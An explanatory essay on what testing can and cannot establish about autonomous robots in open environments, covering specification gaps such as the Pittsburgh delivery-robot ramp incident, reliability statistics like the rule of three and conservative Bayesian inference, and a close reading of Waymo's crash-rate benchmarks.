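# Verification and validation of autonomous robots: what testing can and cannot establish in open environments

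## Verification, validation and open environments

An autonomous robot is a physical machine, such as a driverless taxi, pavement delivery cart or underwater inspection craft, that chooses its own actions towards a goal with little or no human intervention. Before such a machine works among people, its makers and regulators want evidence that it will behave acceptably. Engineers divide the work of gathering this evidence into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means checking that both the system and its specification serve the actual need in the setting where the system will be used.

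A delivery robot might have the rule "stop for any pedestrian in the crossing". If testers send people into the crossing a thousand times, by day and by night, and the robot stops every time, they have verified the rule as far as testing can. But the same robot might stand on the dropped kerb, the short ramp that joins the pavement to the road, while it waits for the lights to change. A wheelchair user coming from the far side could then reach the ramp as the signal runs out and be unable to leave the road, even though the robot has broken no rule, because nobody wrote one about where it should wait.

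Something close to this happened in Pittsburgh in October 2019. *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019) reported that Starship Technologies had just begun testing about 25 delivery robots around the University of Pittsburgh. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a robot motionless on the ramp ahead of her. In her account, which the disability-journalism centre NCDJ (2019) excerpted, the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she escaped by climbing the kerb beside the ramp. Starship told the trade site The Spoon, for *Starship's Robots Pulled From University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*, that its footage confirmed she could get onto the pavement. This is compatible with her account, in which she reached the pavement by the kerb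 rather than the ramp.

Why the robot was there matters more for testing than how long it stayed. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, the robots apparently wait in the ramp before they cross. If so, nothing had malfunctioned, and every robot in the fleet would do the same at every similar crossing. Another wheelchair user told Martines about sitting behind one through three changes of the lights. Out of explicit concern for wheelchair users, the city had made Starship meet two community groups before it issued permits, but this process failed to catch the omission it was meant to catch. Starship changed its map of the intersection to leave more room. The university resumed the tests after a software change and declared the service operational the following January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

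Companies often answer complaints about their robots by pointing to their testing. When a man with cerebral palsy complained in 2025 that a Serve Robotics machine had repeatedly blocked him and cut him off, the company replied that it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). That may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether the tests included anyone who moves as he does.

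### What the standards mean by the two words

Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic and software systems, verification confirms that a system fulfils its requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A note in the standard narrows validation to a check against the safety requirements specification. On that reading, a robot could pass both checks and still block the ramp. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* compares these definitions and finds that they include no term for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover.

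In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the user, while verification does not. Usage of the two terms is not yet settled. NIST was still inviting comments on the definitions in August 2026, when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

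In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues at Bosch (2019) distinguish a system's stated purpose from its intended purpose. Each step from product idea to working code rests on assumptions, many of them unspoken, and a wrong assumption creates a gap between these purposes that carries over into later steps. Engineers can then verify the finished system thoroughly against its specification and still have a system that fails its intended purpose. Validation in the wider sense means finding that gap, which is harder than verification because there is no complete document to check against.

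### From sensors to wheels

In *Autonomics* (2019), Harel, Marron and Sifakis divide autonomous behaviour into five functions. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and other signals into information, such as "person, four metres ahead". Reflection uses that information to update a model of the surroundings. Goal management picks the goals that matter at the moment, planning computes a course of action for the motors and steering to carry out, and self-adaptation adjusts goals and planning over time. Errors compound along this chain because each function works on what the previous one delivers. Edsger Dijkstra estimated in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p to the power N. If each component has a 99% chance of being correct, a system of five has about a 95% chance,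 and a system of a hundred has about a 37% chance.

The formula treats the components as independent, but a robot's components depend on one another. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as an example. Its localisation software estimates the robot's position from laser scans and wheel movement, and its navigation software relies on that estimate to avoid obstacles. If the estimate is half a metre out, the navigation software may steer the robot into a chair even if it has no faults of its own. The next scan may also reveal the chair in time, so feedback can correct errors as well as spread them. A developer therefore cannot calculate a score for the whole robot by multiplying the scores of its components. Even a simple rule such as "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away"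 involves perceiving, deciding and braking. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) judge that engineers may be able to verify each of these at its own level, but that the step from one level to the next remains difficult.

### What a test needs

Chur and colleagues list four parts of a test case: the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome, and the state afterwards. In one example, a robot starts in a restaurant's kitchen with the restaurant's map loaded and receives a command to go to Table 3. It should avoid whatever moves into its path, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, and stop within 0.3 metres of the table.

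The test then needs an oracle, which is the rule or person that decides whether the observed behaviour counts as a pass. For the speed limit, a few lines of code that read the speed log are enough. Another requirement in the same example, "The robot shall not crash into people", requires a decision about whether brushing a sleeve is a crash. Much of what people want from a robot in public is harder still to judge, because they want it to be reasonable, and Leahy and colleagues observe that conduct which is obviously reasonable to a human is very difficult to write down as requirements. The robot on the Pittsburgh ramp, for example, would have passed a test that counted only collisions.

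The operational design domain, a term from the car industry, is the set of stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, times) in which a system is meant to work. For a delivery robot, the domain might be the pavements of one campus, in daylight, without snow. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation within that domain arises in actual use.

A tester can stay within the domain and still get the profile wrong. Suppose a robot meets a wheelchair user in one crossing out of 2,000. A trial of 500 crossings, drawn fairly from ordinary use, has about a 78% chance of including no such meeting, yet a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day will have one every two days on average. The usual remedy is a larger or better-chosen sample, but the tester must then know which features of a situation matter. Poddey and colleagues point out that this depends on the robot as well as the street.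 Metal structures can strongly affect a robot that steers by radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant unless the robot has a sensor that responds to it. Without this analysis, nobody can show that a sample is representative, as statistical arguments require.

### Closed and open environments

An industrial arm inside a cage works in a closed environment. The cage keeps people out, parts arrive in known positions, and the lighting stays the same. Engineers can list what may go wrong, such as a missing part or an open gate, and program the arm to stop if anything else happens. Leahy and colleagues call such a machine automated rather than autonomous, however sophisticated it is, because engineers can predict all of its behaviour, including its decisions, when its surroundings are strictly controlled.

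An open environment is a setting, such as a street, where no one controls what happens and the kinds of events that matter cannot all be listed beforehand. One reason they cannot be listed is the number of combinations, since twenty yes-or-no features of a scene already give more than a million different scenes. Another is that new things keep appearing, including after the robot has gone on sale. Harel and colleagues show how quickly questions multiply even for a modest valet-parking robot, such as whether it will notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it will do if someone chases it, yelling. A developer who can answer these questions well must still persuade customers that the robot will handle situations nobody has asked about yet.

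Robots also change the environment they work in. In Chicago in 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots clogged a pavement as they left their station at the start of the day. According to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company attributed this to a deployment error that made several of them reroute at once. A trial of one robot on an empty pavement could not have produced that cluster.

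Open environments add a second kind of uncertainty to ordinary chance. Some of what a robot meets is random, such as scatter in laser readings or a wheel slipping on a wet leaf. Engineers know these things happen and can measure how often, so more trials give a better estimate. Other uncertainty comes from not knowing what may happen at all, which Leahy and colleagues discuss as epistemic uncertainty. Repeating the same trials does not reduce it. If no test has a wheelchair user on the road side of the ramp, the tester learns no more about her from the ten-thousandth run than from the first. The resulting failures also differ, because random hardware faults affect individual machines, whereas a gap in the specification is present in every copy of the software and shows up whenever the missing circumstance occurs.

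Poddey and colleagues also warn about tests shaped by the designers' own assumptions. If the team that forgot the wheelchair user also writes the tests, it will leave her out of them too, and the robot will pass. They consider this worse than no evidence, because the pass appears to support a false belief.

### The kinds of evidence

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must go on monitoring and reporting performance after deployment, as described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Across robotics more widely, evidence comes in five main kinds:

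- Operation: records of what robots have done in actual service.
- Physical tests: staged trials of the real machine, on a track, in a laboratory or in a chosen public place.
- Simulation: trials of the robot's software in a computer model of its body and surroundings.
- Formal proof: a mathematical demonstration that the system, or more often a model of it, has a stated property in every case the model allows.
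- Runtime monitoring: checks on the robot's behaviour against set limits while it works, by a component that can also intervene.

Developers may combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why testing cannot show the absence of faults

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from the same notes by Dijkstra, who wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2 to the power 54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them.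 A tester who tried only a sample might never try an input that fails.

The remark is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, and that even when there are infinitely many, testing shows whether the function is correct for the inputs tested.

Neither concession helps much with a robot in a street. Distances, speeds and angles vary continuously, so there is no finite list of inputs. Reducing a scene to 54 yes-or-no features would bring the number of cases down to that of Dijkstra's multiplier circuit, but a physical trial takes far longer than a multiplication. At one minute per trial, the full set would take about 34 billion years. Passing a trial once also does not guarantee that the robot will pass it again, because sensor noise and small variations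 in the motors may make it act differently in what looks to the tester like the same situation. Some of the most informative trials would endanger people, so nobody runs them with people present. Unlike the multiplier's set of inputs, the street also keeps changing after the trials end.

Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of convincingly demonstrating correctness lay in reasoning about a system's internal structure. Robot engineers can do this for parts of their software. It is much harder where the robot runs on large learned models, for which NIST considers formal verification generally out of reach. It is impossible for the robot's surroundings, which nobody designed. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* states that even when engineers can fully analyse a robot's decision-making, they may prove that it always tries to make the right decision,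 but they can never guarantee what effects that decision will have outside the robot.

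## What failure-free operation proves about the rate of failure

Testers cannot put a robot through every case, but they can treat its trials as a sample and estimate how often it would fail in the long run. Suppose a delivery robot makes 500 street crossings without a failure. If each crossing succeeds independently with probability R, the probability that n crossings in a row succeed is R^n. A robot that fails on average once in 100 crossings would complete 500 without a failure about 0.7% of the time, so the record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. It is hardly any evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, because a robot with that rate would complete 500 crossings without a failure about 61% of the time.

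The confidence C with which testers can rule out a reliability of R or worse is the chance that such a robot would have failed at least once by now:

C = 1 − R^n, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When the failure rate p = 1 − R is small, ln(R) is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both multiples for industrial safety functions. The robot with 500 clean crossings has a 95% upper bound of 0.6%, so a fleet making 1,000 crossings a day could fail six times a day and still be consistent with the trial.

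This kind of confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is not the probability that the robot is good enough.

### Why rare deaths take so many miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

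If people die during testing, the testers can estimate the death rate, but an estimate based on few deaths is unreliable. The 95% margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Suppose they are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a trial would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Over that distance, the cars would be involved in about 99 deaths and human drivers in about 124. Over much shorter distances, random variation could easily obscure a difference of that proportion. A 50% chance of detecting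 it would require 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 215 billion.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
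| Rate below the human one, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human benchmark also changes, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and then rising to about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate, the failure-free requirement drops to about 224 million miles because the human record is worse. Kalra and Paddock considered such distances impossible to drive before release, and that still holds. Waymo's driverless taxis passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but they drove those miles in public service, after release.

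### Aircraft-grade targets and backup software

Civil aviation sets a much harder target for critical systems, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

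Butler and Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test for rates like this. At one failure per billion hours, a tester with one unit would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a failure, and a single failure is a poor basis for an estimate. Their own example sets a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average wait for one failure is over a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

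Having separate teams write three versions of the program and letting the majority decide does not solve this problem, because programmers given the same task tend to make mistakes in the same places. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and the tester would need to measure only the modest reliability of each version. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli recount, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two separately written obstacle detectors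 might both miss a glass door for this reason.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, which found that voting among three versions cut failures five- to ninefold on average. But nobody can establish a very low joint failure rate without measuring it directly. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the tester might then conclude that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

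Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because testers first find the faults that show up often. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the accumulated test time rose almost twelvefold.

Testing can support more modest targets. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The target for its shutdown software was one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulator accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability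 claim could be made. Representative testing later supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. By the formula, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for such a claim at 99% confidence. A warehouse robot's emergency stop could undergo that many demands in a few weeks.

### Even odds for the next stretch

Someone sharing a building with a robot may care less about an upper bound on its failure rate than about whether it will run for the next year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini answered this kind of question for a tester who starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate. They averaged over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that better fit the failure-free record. After t hours without failure, the chance of running a further s hours without failure is then t / (t + s).

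When s equals t, this probability is one half. A robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 and a one-in-three chance of getting through the next 2,000. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the tester would need 19,000 hours without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first. The formula depends on how one represents ignorance of the failure rate, and statisticians can dispute that choice, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that changing it cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

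### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a robot before the trial, such as how it was built and how it performed in the laboratory, and Bayesian statistics lets them take this into account. They state a prior, which is a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and use Bayes' theorem to update it with the trial results. But few people can honestly state a whole distribution. If they pick a convenient curve instead, its shape adds assumptions that nobody has defended, and those assumptions can determine the conclusion when the trial contains no failures.

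Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the beliefs she can justify, then uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of probability falls on a system that always fails, which makes the chance of failure on the next demand about one in 95. Fifty demands without a failure rule out such a system, and the worst-case figure improves to about one in 1,750. It can never get better than one in 2,000, however long testing continues, because the expert has stated no belief about failure probabilities below that.

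Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the car problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of her probability lies just above the human death rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Her starting odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so driving without a death has to only roughly double the odds. This takes 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

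A strong prior can increase the mileage needed if a death occurs. To support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after a single death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, while someone who starts with a flat prior needs about 1.15 billion. Her prior allows for the possibility that, if the car is good enough, it is so safe that a death would be almost incredible. In that worst case, a death is strong evidence that the car is not good enough.

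The saving of 200 million miles therefore comes entirely from the starting figure of 90%, so the assessor must be able to explain its source. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might rest on simulation and on verification of a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a halt. The figure should be based on the fraction of systems passing similar checks that later proved free of dangerous faults, but such records are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini also show that a maker's track record provides little support for confidence in a new product. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, even if the new product is similar to the old ones, and no accepted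 measure of similarity exists for software.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend using formal methods to turn expert judgement into probabilities and checking whether the conclusion changes under other defensible priors. These steps let others inspect the judgement, but they cannot supply missing evidence. An assessor also cannot reuse a cautious prior for a different question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

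### Four premises, tried on robots

In their basic form, these calculations assume that the system does not change, that the trials are independent, that the trials have the same operational profile as later use, and that testers notice every failure.

A robot can change without anyone touching it. Brakes wear, lenses get dirty, and software may carry data over from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that cannot go above 65,535. The program runs correctly that many times and always fails on the next run. If a hospital robot counted its deliveries this way, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 20,000 on the day before it broke down. A software update also, strictly speaking, restarts the count of failure-free runs unless someone can show why the old results still apply.

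Trials are not independent when their outcomes share a cause. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 clean runs down a corridor, in 20 batches of 50, and the light is the same throughout each batch. If its failures depend only on the light, the runs count as only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 0.3%. A company makes a similar error when it adds up hours across a fleet. A million robots running for one hour each log as many hours as one robot running for a million hours, but they would never reveal a memory leak that stops the machine after ten hours. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to trials that may be linked in this way, using a separate probability that a failure follows a failure.

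The premise that future use will match the past operational profile is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a delivery robot has made 3,000 crossings without failure, only 30 of them at night. The rule of three bounds its failure rate at 0.1%, but the bound for night crossings alone is nearly 10%. If the company then makes half its deliveries after dark, the bound for the new service is close to 5%. Testers can easily check the time of day, but they may not know about other conditions the robot depends on. In a case that Ladkin and Littlewood recount, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A satellite signal had been present throughout its past operation, but no log would have recorded that.

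Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the new distribution of inputs must be identical to the earlier one, not just similar. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. They regard such cases as a reason to distrust software failure rates altogether, since software does not wear out and always fails in the same circumstances. Bishop and colleagues attribute the randomness to our not knowing which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise. This view seems better. On it, the leap-day program does not refute the statistics, because the four years did not include a 29 February, though a tester who relied on those years would be just as wrong.

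Failures can also go unrecorded, as the one on the Pittsburgh ramp would have if nobody had complained. If testers notice only half of all failures, the upper bound from a failure-free record doubles to 6/n. Testers rarely know what share they miss. When a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the oracle.

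Even a complete list of failures may have too little detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason, and that makes one mistake after a long clean record. If the log records only "a failure", an assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further clean decisions. If the log also records the type of mistake, an assessor with the same prior beliefs may never regain it. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor would almost never make this type of mistake, so in the worst case a single one is evidence of a bad monitor. The second assessor can regain confidence only by justifying a minimum rate for each type of mistake, even in a good monitor. The assessor with the less detailed log therefore ends up more confident, despite assuming the worst throughout.

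### Counting smaller mishaps instead

Since deaths are so rare, testers can count something more common. In Kalra and Paddock's table, it takes 3.9 million miles without an injury to match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to match the rate of reported crashes. Their hundred cars could drive either distance in about two months or less. For a pavement robot, the more common event may itself be the harm that matters. If the robot blocks someone's way once in 200 crossings, a trial of a few thousand crossings will very probably reveal it, provided that someone records such events. A high rate of small mishaps can also be reason enough to keep a robot out of service before a serious one happens.

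A low rate of minor events is harder to interpret, because it can be used to estimate deaths only if minor and serious events occur in a known ratio. Human drivers have about one death for every 71 reported injuries, but a machine that makes different mistakes may have a different ratio. A car that brakes early in slow traffic could halve the number of injuries and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry at motorway speed. If its injuries were three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by half even though injuries had halved. For similar reasons, the number of times a human driver has to take over from the car is a doubtful substitute for the death rate. Zhao and colleagues consider its trend useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Engineers may be able to argue for a link between minor and serious events from the physics of the crashes, such as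 lower impact speeds, but they would have to count deaths to measure the ratio directly.

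## What the record of driverless taxis shows

The largest public crash record of any robot in an open environment comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The latest release of Waymo's Safety Impact page, from September 2026, reports that the taxis had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

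| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

Waymo publishes rates and percentages, and the counts can be calculated from them. The intervals treat crashes as random events and the human rate as exact. Treating the human rate as exact makes little difference because it is based on billions of miles. The intervals account only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if Waymo had chosen the wrong roads or the wrong kind of crash for the comparison.

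### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crashes come from reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires of every operator of automated cars. Until 2025 these covered even a scrape. Human crashes come from police records, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of those with only property damage never reach the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbags, which both sources record fairly well, and builds the human figure in five steps:

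1. Count the human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes, in the counties where Waymo operates. The count includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road the taxis use, without freeways. It has to be a count of vehicles because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 of them. Anyone who counted crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
2. Divide by the miles that such vehicles drove on those roads.
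3. Correct for unreported crashes. If the police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is 1/0.68, or 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo applies this correction only to the any-injury figure.
4. Weight the rate by place. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 3.25.
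5. Multiply by Waymo's mileage and compare the result with Waymo's own crashes, whoever caused them.

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit untouched vehicles. In one such crash, a pickup truck went off an elevated road after another driver tried to get around a Waymo stopped on a freeway.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest release, Waymo had 15 such collisions with injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and this type makes up almost half of its injury crashes.

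The benchmark does not account for the time of day because public mileage data are annual averages. A separate analysis on Waymo's site, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that the taxis drive disproportionately late at night, when crashes are more common. After adjusting for this and for location, it estimated the reduction at 82% for injuries (95% interval 77% to 88%) and 90% for serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

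The correction for unreported crashes affects the number of injuries avoided more than the percentage reduction. Without it, the benchmark would be 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be 74%. But in its September announcement, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, which assumes at least one injured person per crash. Without the correction, that figure would be about 510, so "at least" is too strong.

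### Checks from outside Waymo's count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) addressed the reporting problem by lowering the crash count for automated cars instead of raising the human count. They read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They judged that 22% might meet this test. The test is subjective, but their judgments agreed reasonably well with the files, which mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they coded as reportable and 16% of the rest.

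Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of the qualifying crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes it was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own result, even though the underlying rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while on Waymo's page they are 0.67 and 3.77. Both of the page's figures are about two and a half times as high, so the ratio hardly changes.

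The two methods agree less well in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study imply about 76% fewer. The study's reduction for all reportable crashes is only 35%. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the study's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive. Weighting seems right for a taxi that works mostly downtown, but the size of the San Francisco result then depends heavily on how well Waymo has done it.

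Insurance claims offer another check, since neither the police nor Waymo decides who files one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Di Lillo and colleagues found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same regions, and 86% and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models. The 92% figure rests on only two claims, so its interval is wide, at roughly 71% to 99%. The claims come from outside Waymo, but its staff wrote the analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re, according to NBC Bay Area. Liability claims also depend on who was at fault, so they complement a count that ignores fault.

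*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car was struck about eight times as often as it struck the other vehicle. The mix of crash types cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often, but it fits the pattern in Waymo's own figures.

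Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often per mile than into the back of a human-driven car, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. This suggests that needless abrupt braking isn't causing other drivers to hit Waymos from behind more often. If it were, the extra crashes would lower the share in which the Waymo was the striking vehicle, making Waymos look safer than they are.

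Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines the reports of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The article identifies only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame, a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica. But Waymo wrote these reports, and wording can influence a reader. Jang had a language model classify crashes from similar narratives. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the damage data for the rear-end result.

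### Deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries or worse but does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At least two fatal crashes occurred during the 271.3 million miles. One happened in San Francisco in January 2025 and was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. In the other, in Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him into the path of another car. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal filing, which lists the injury as a fatality. Waymo counts only three crashes with serious injuries or worse, so at most one more was fatal, unless some are missing because Waymo could not obtain the police report.

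The rule of three applies only to a record without events. With one event the 3 becomes 4.74, and with two it becomes 6.30. These are the average counts at which so few events would occur only 5% of the time. For 271.3 million miles, the bounds are:

| Fatal crashes | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |

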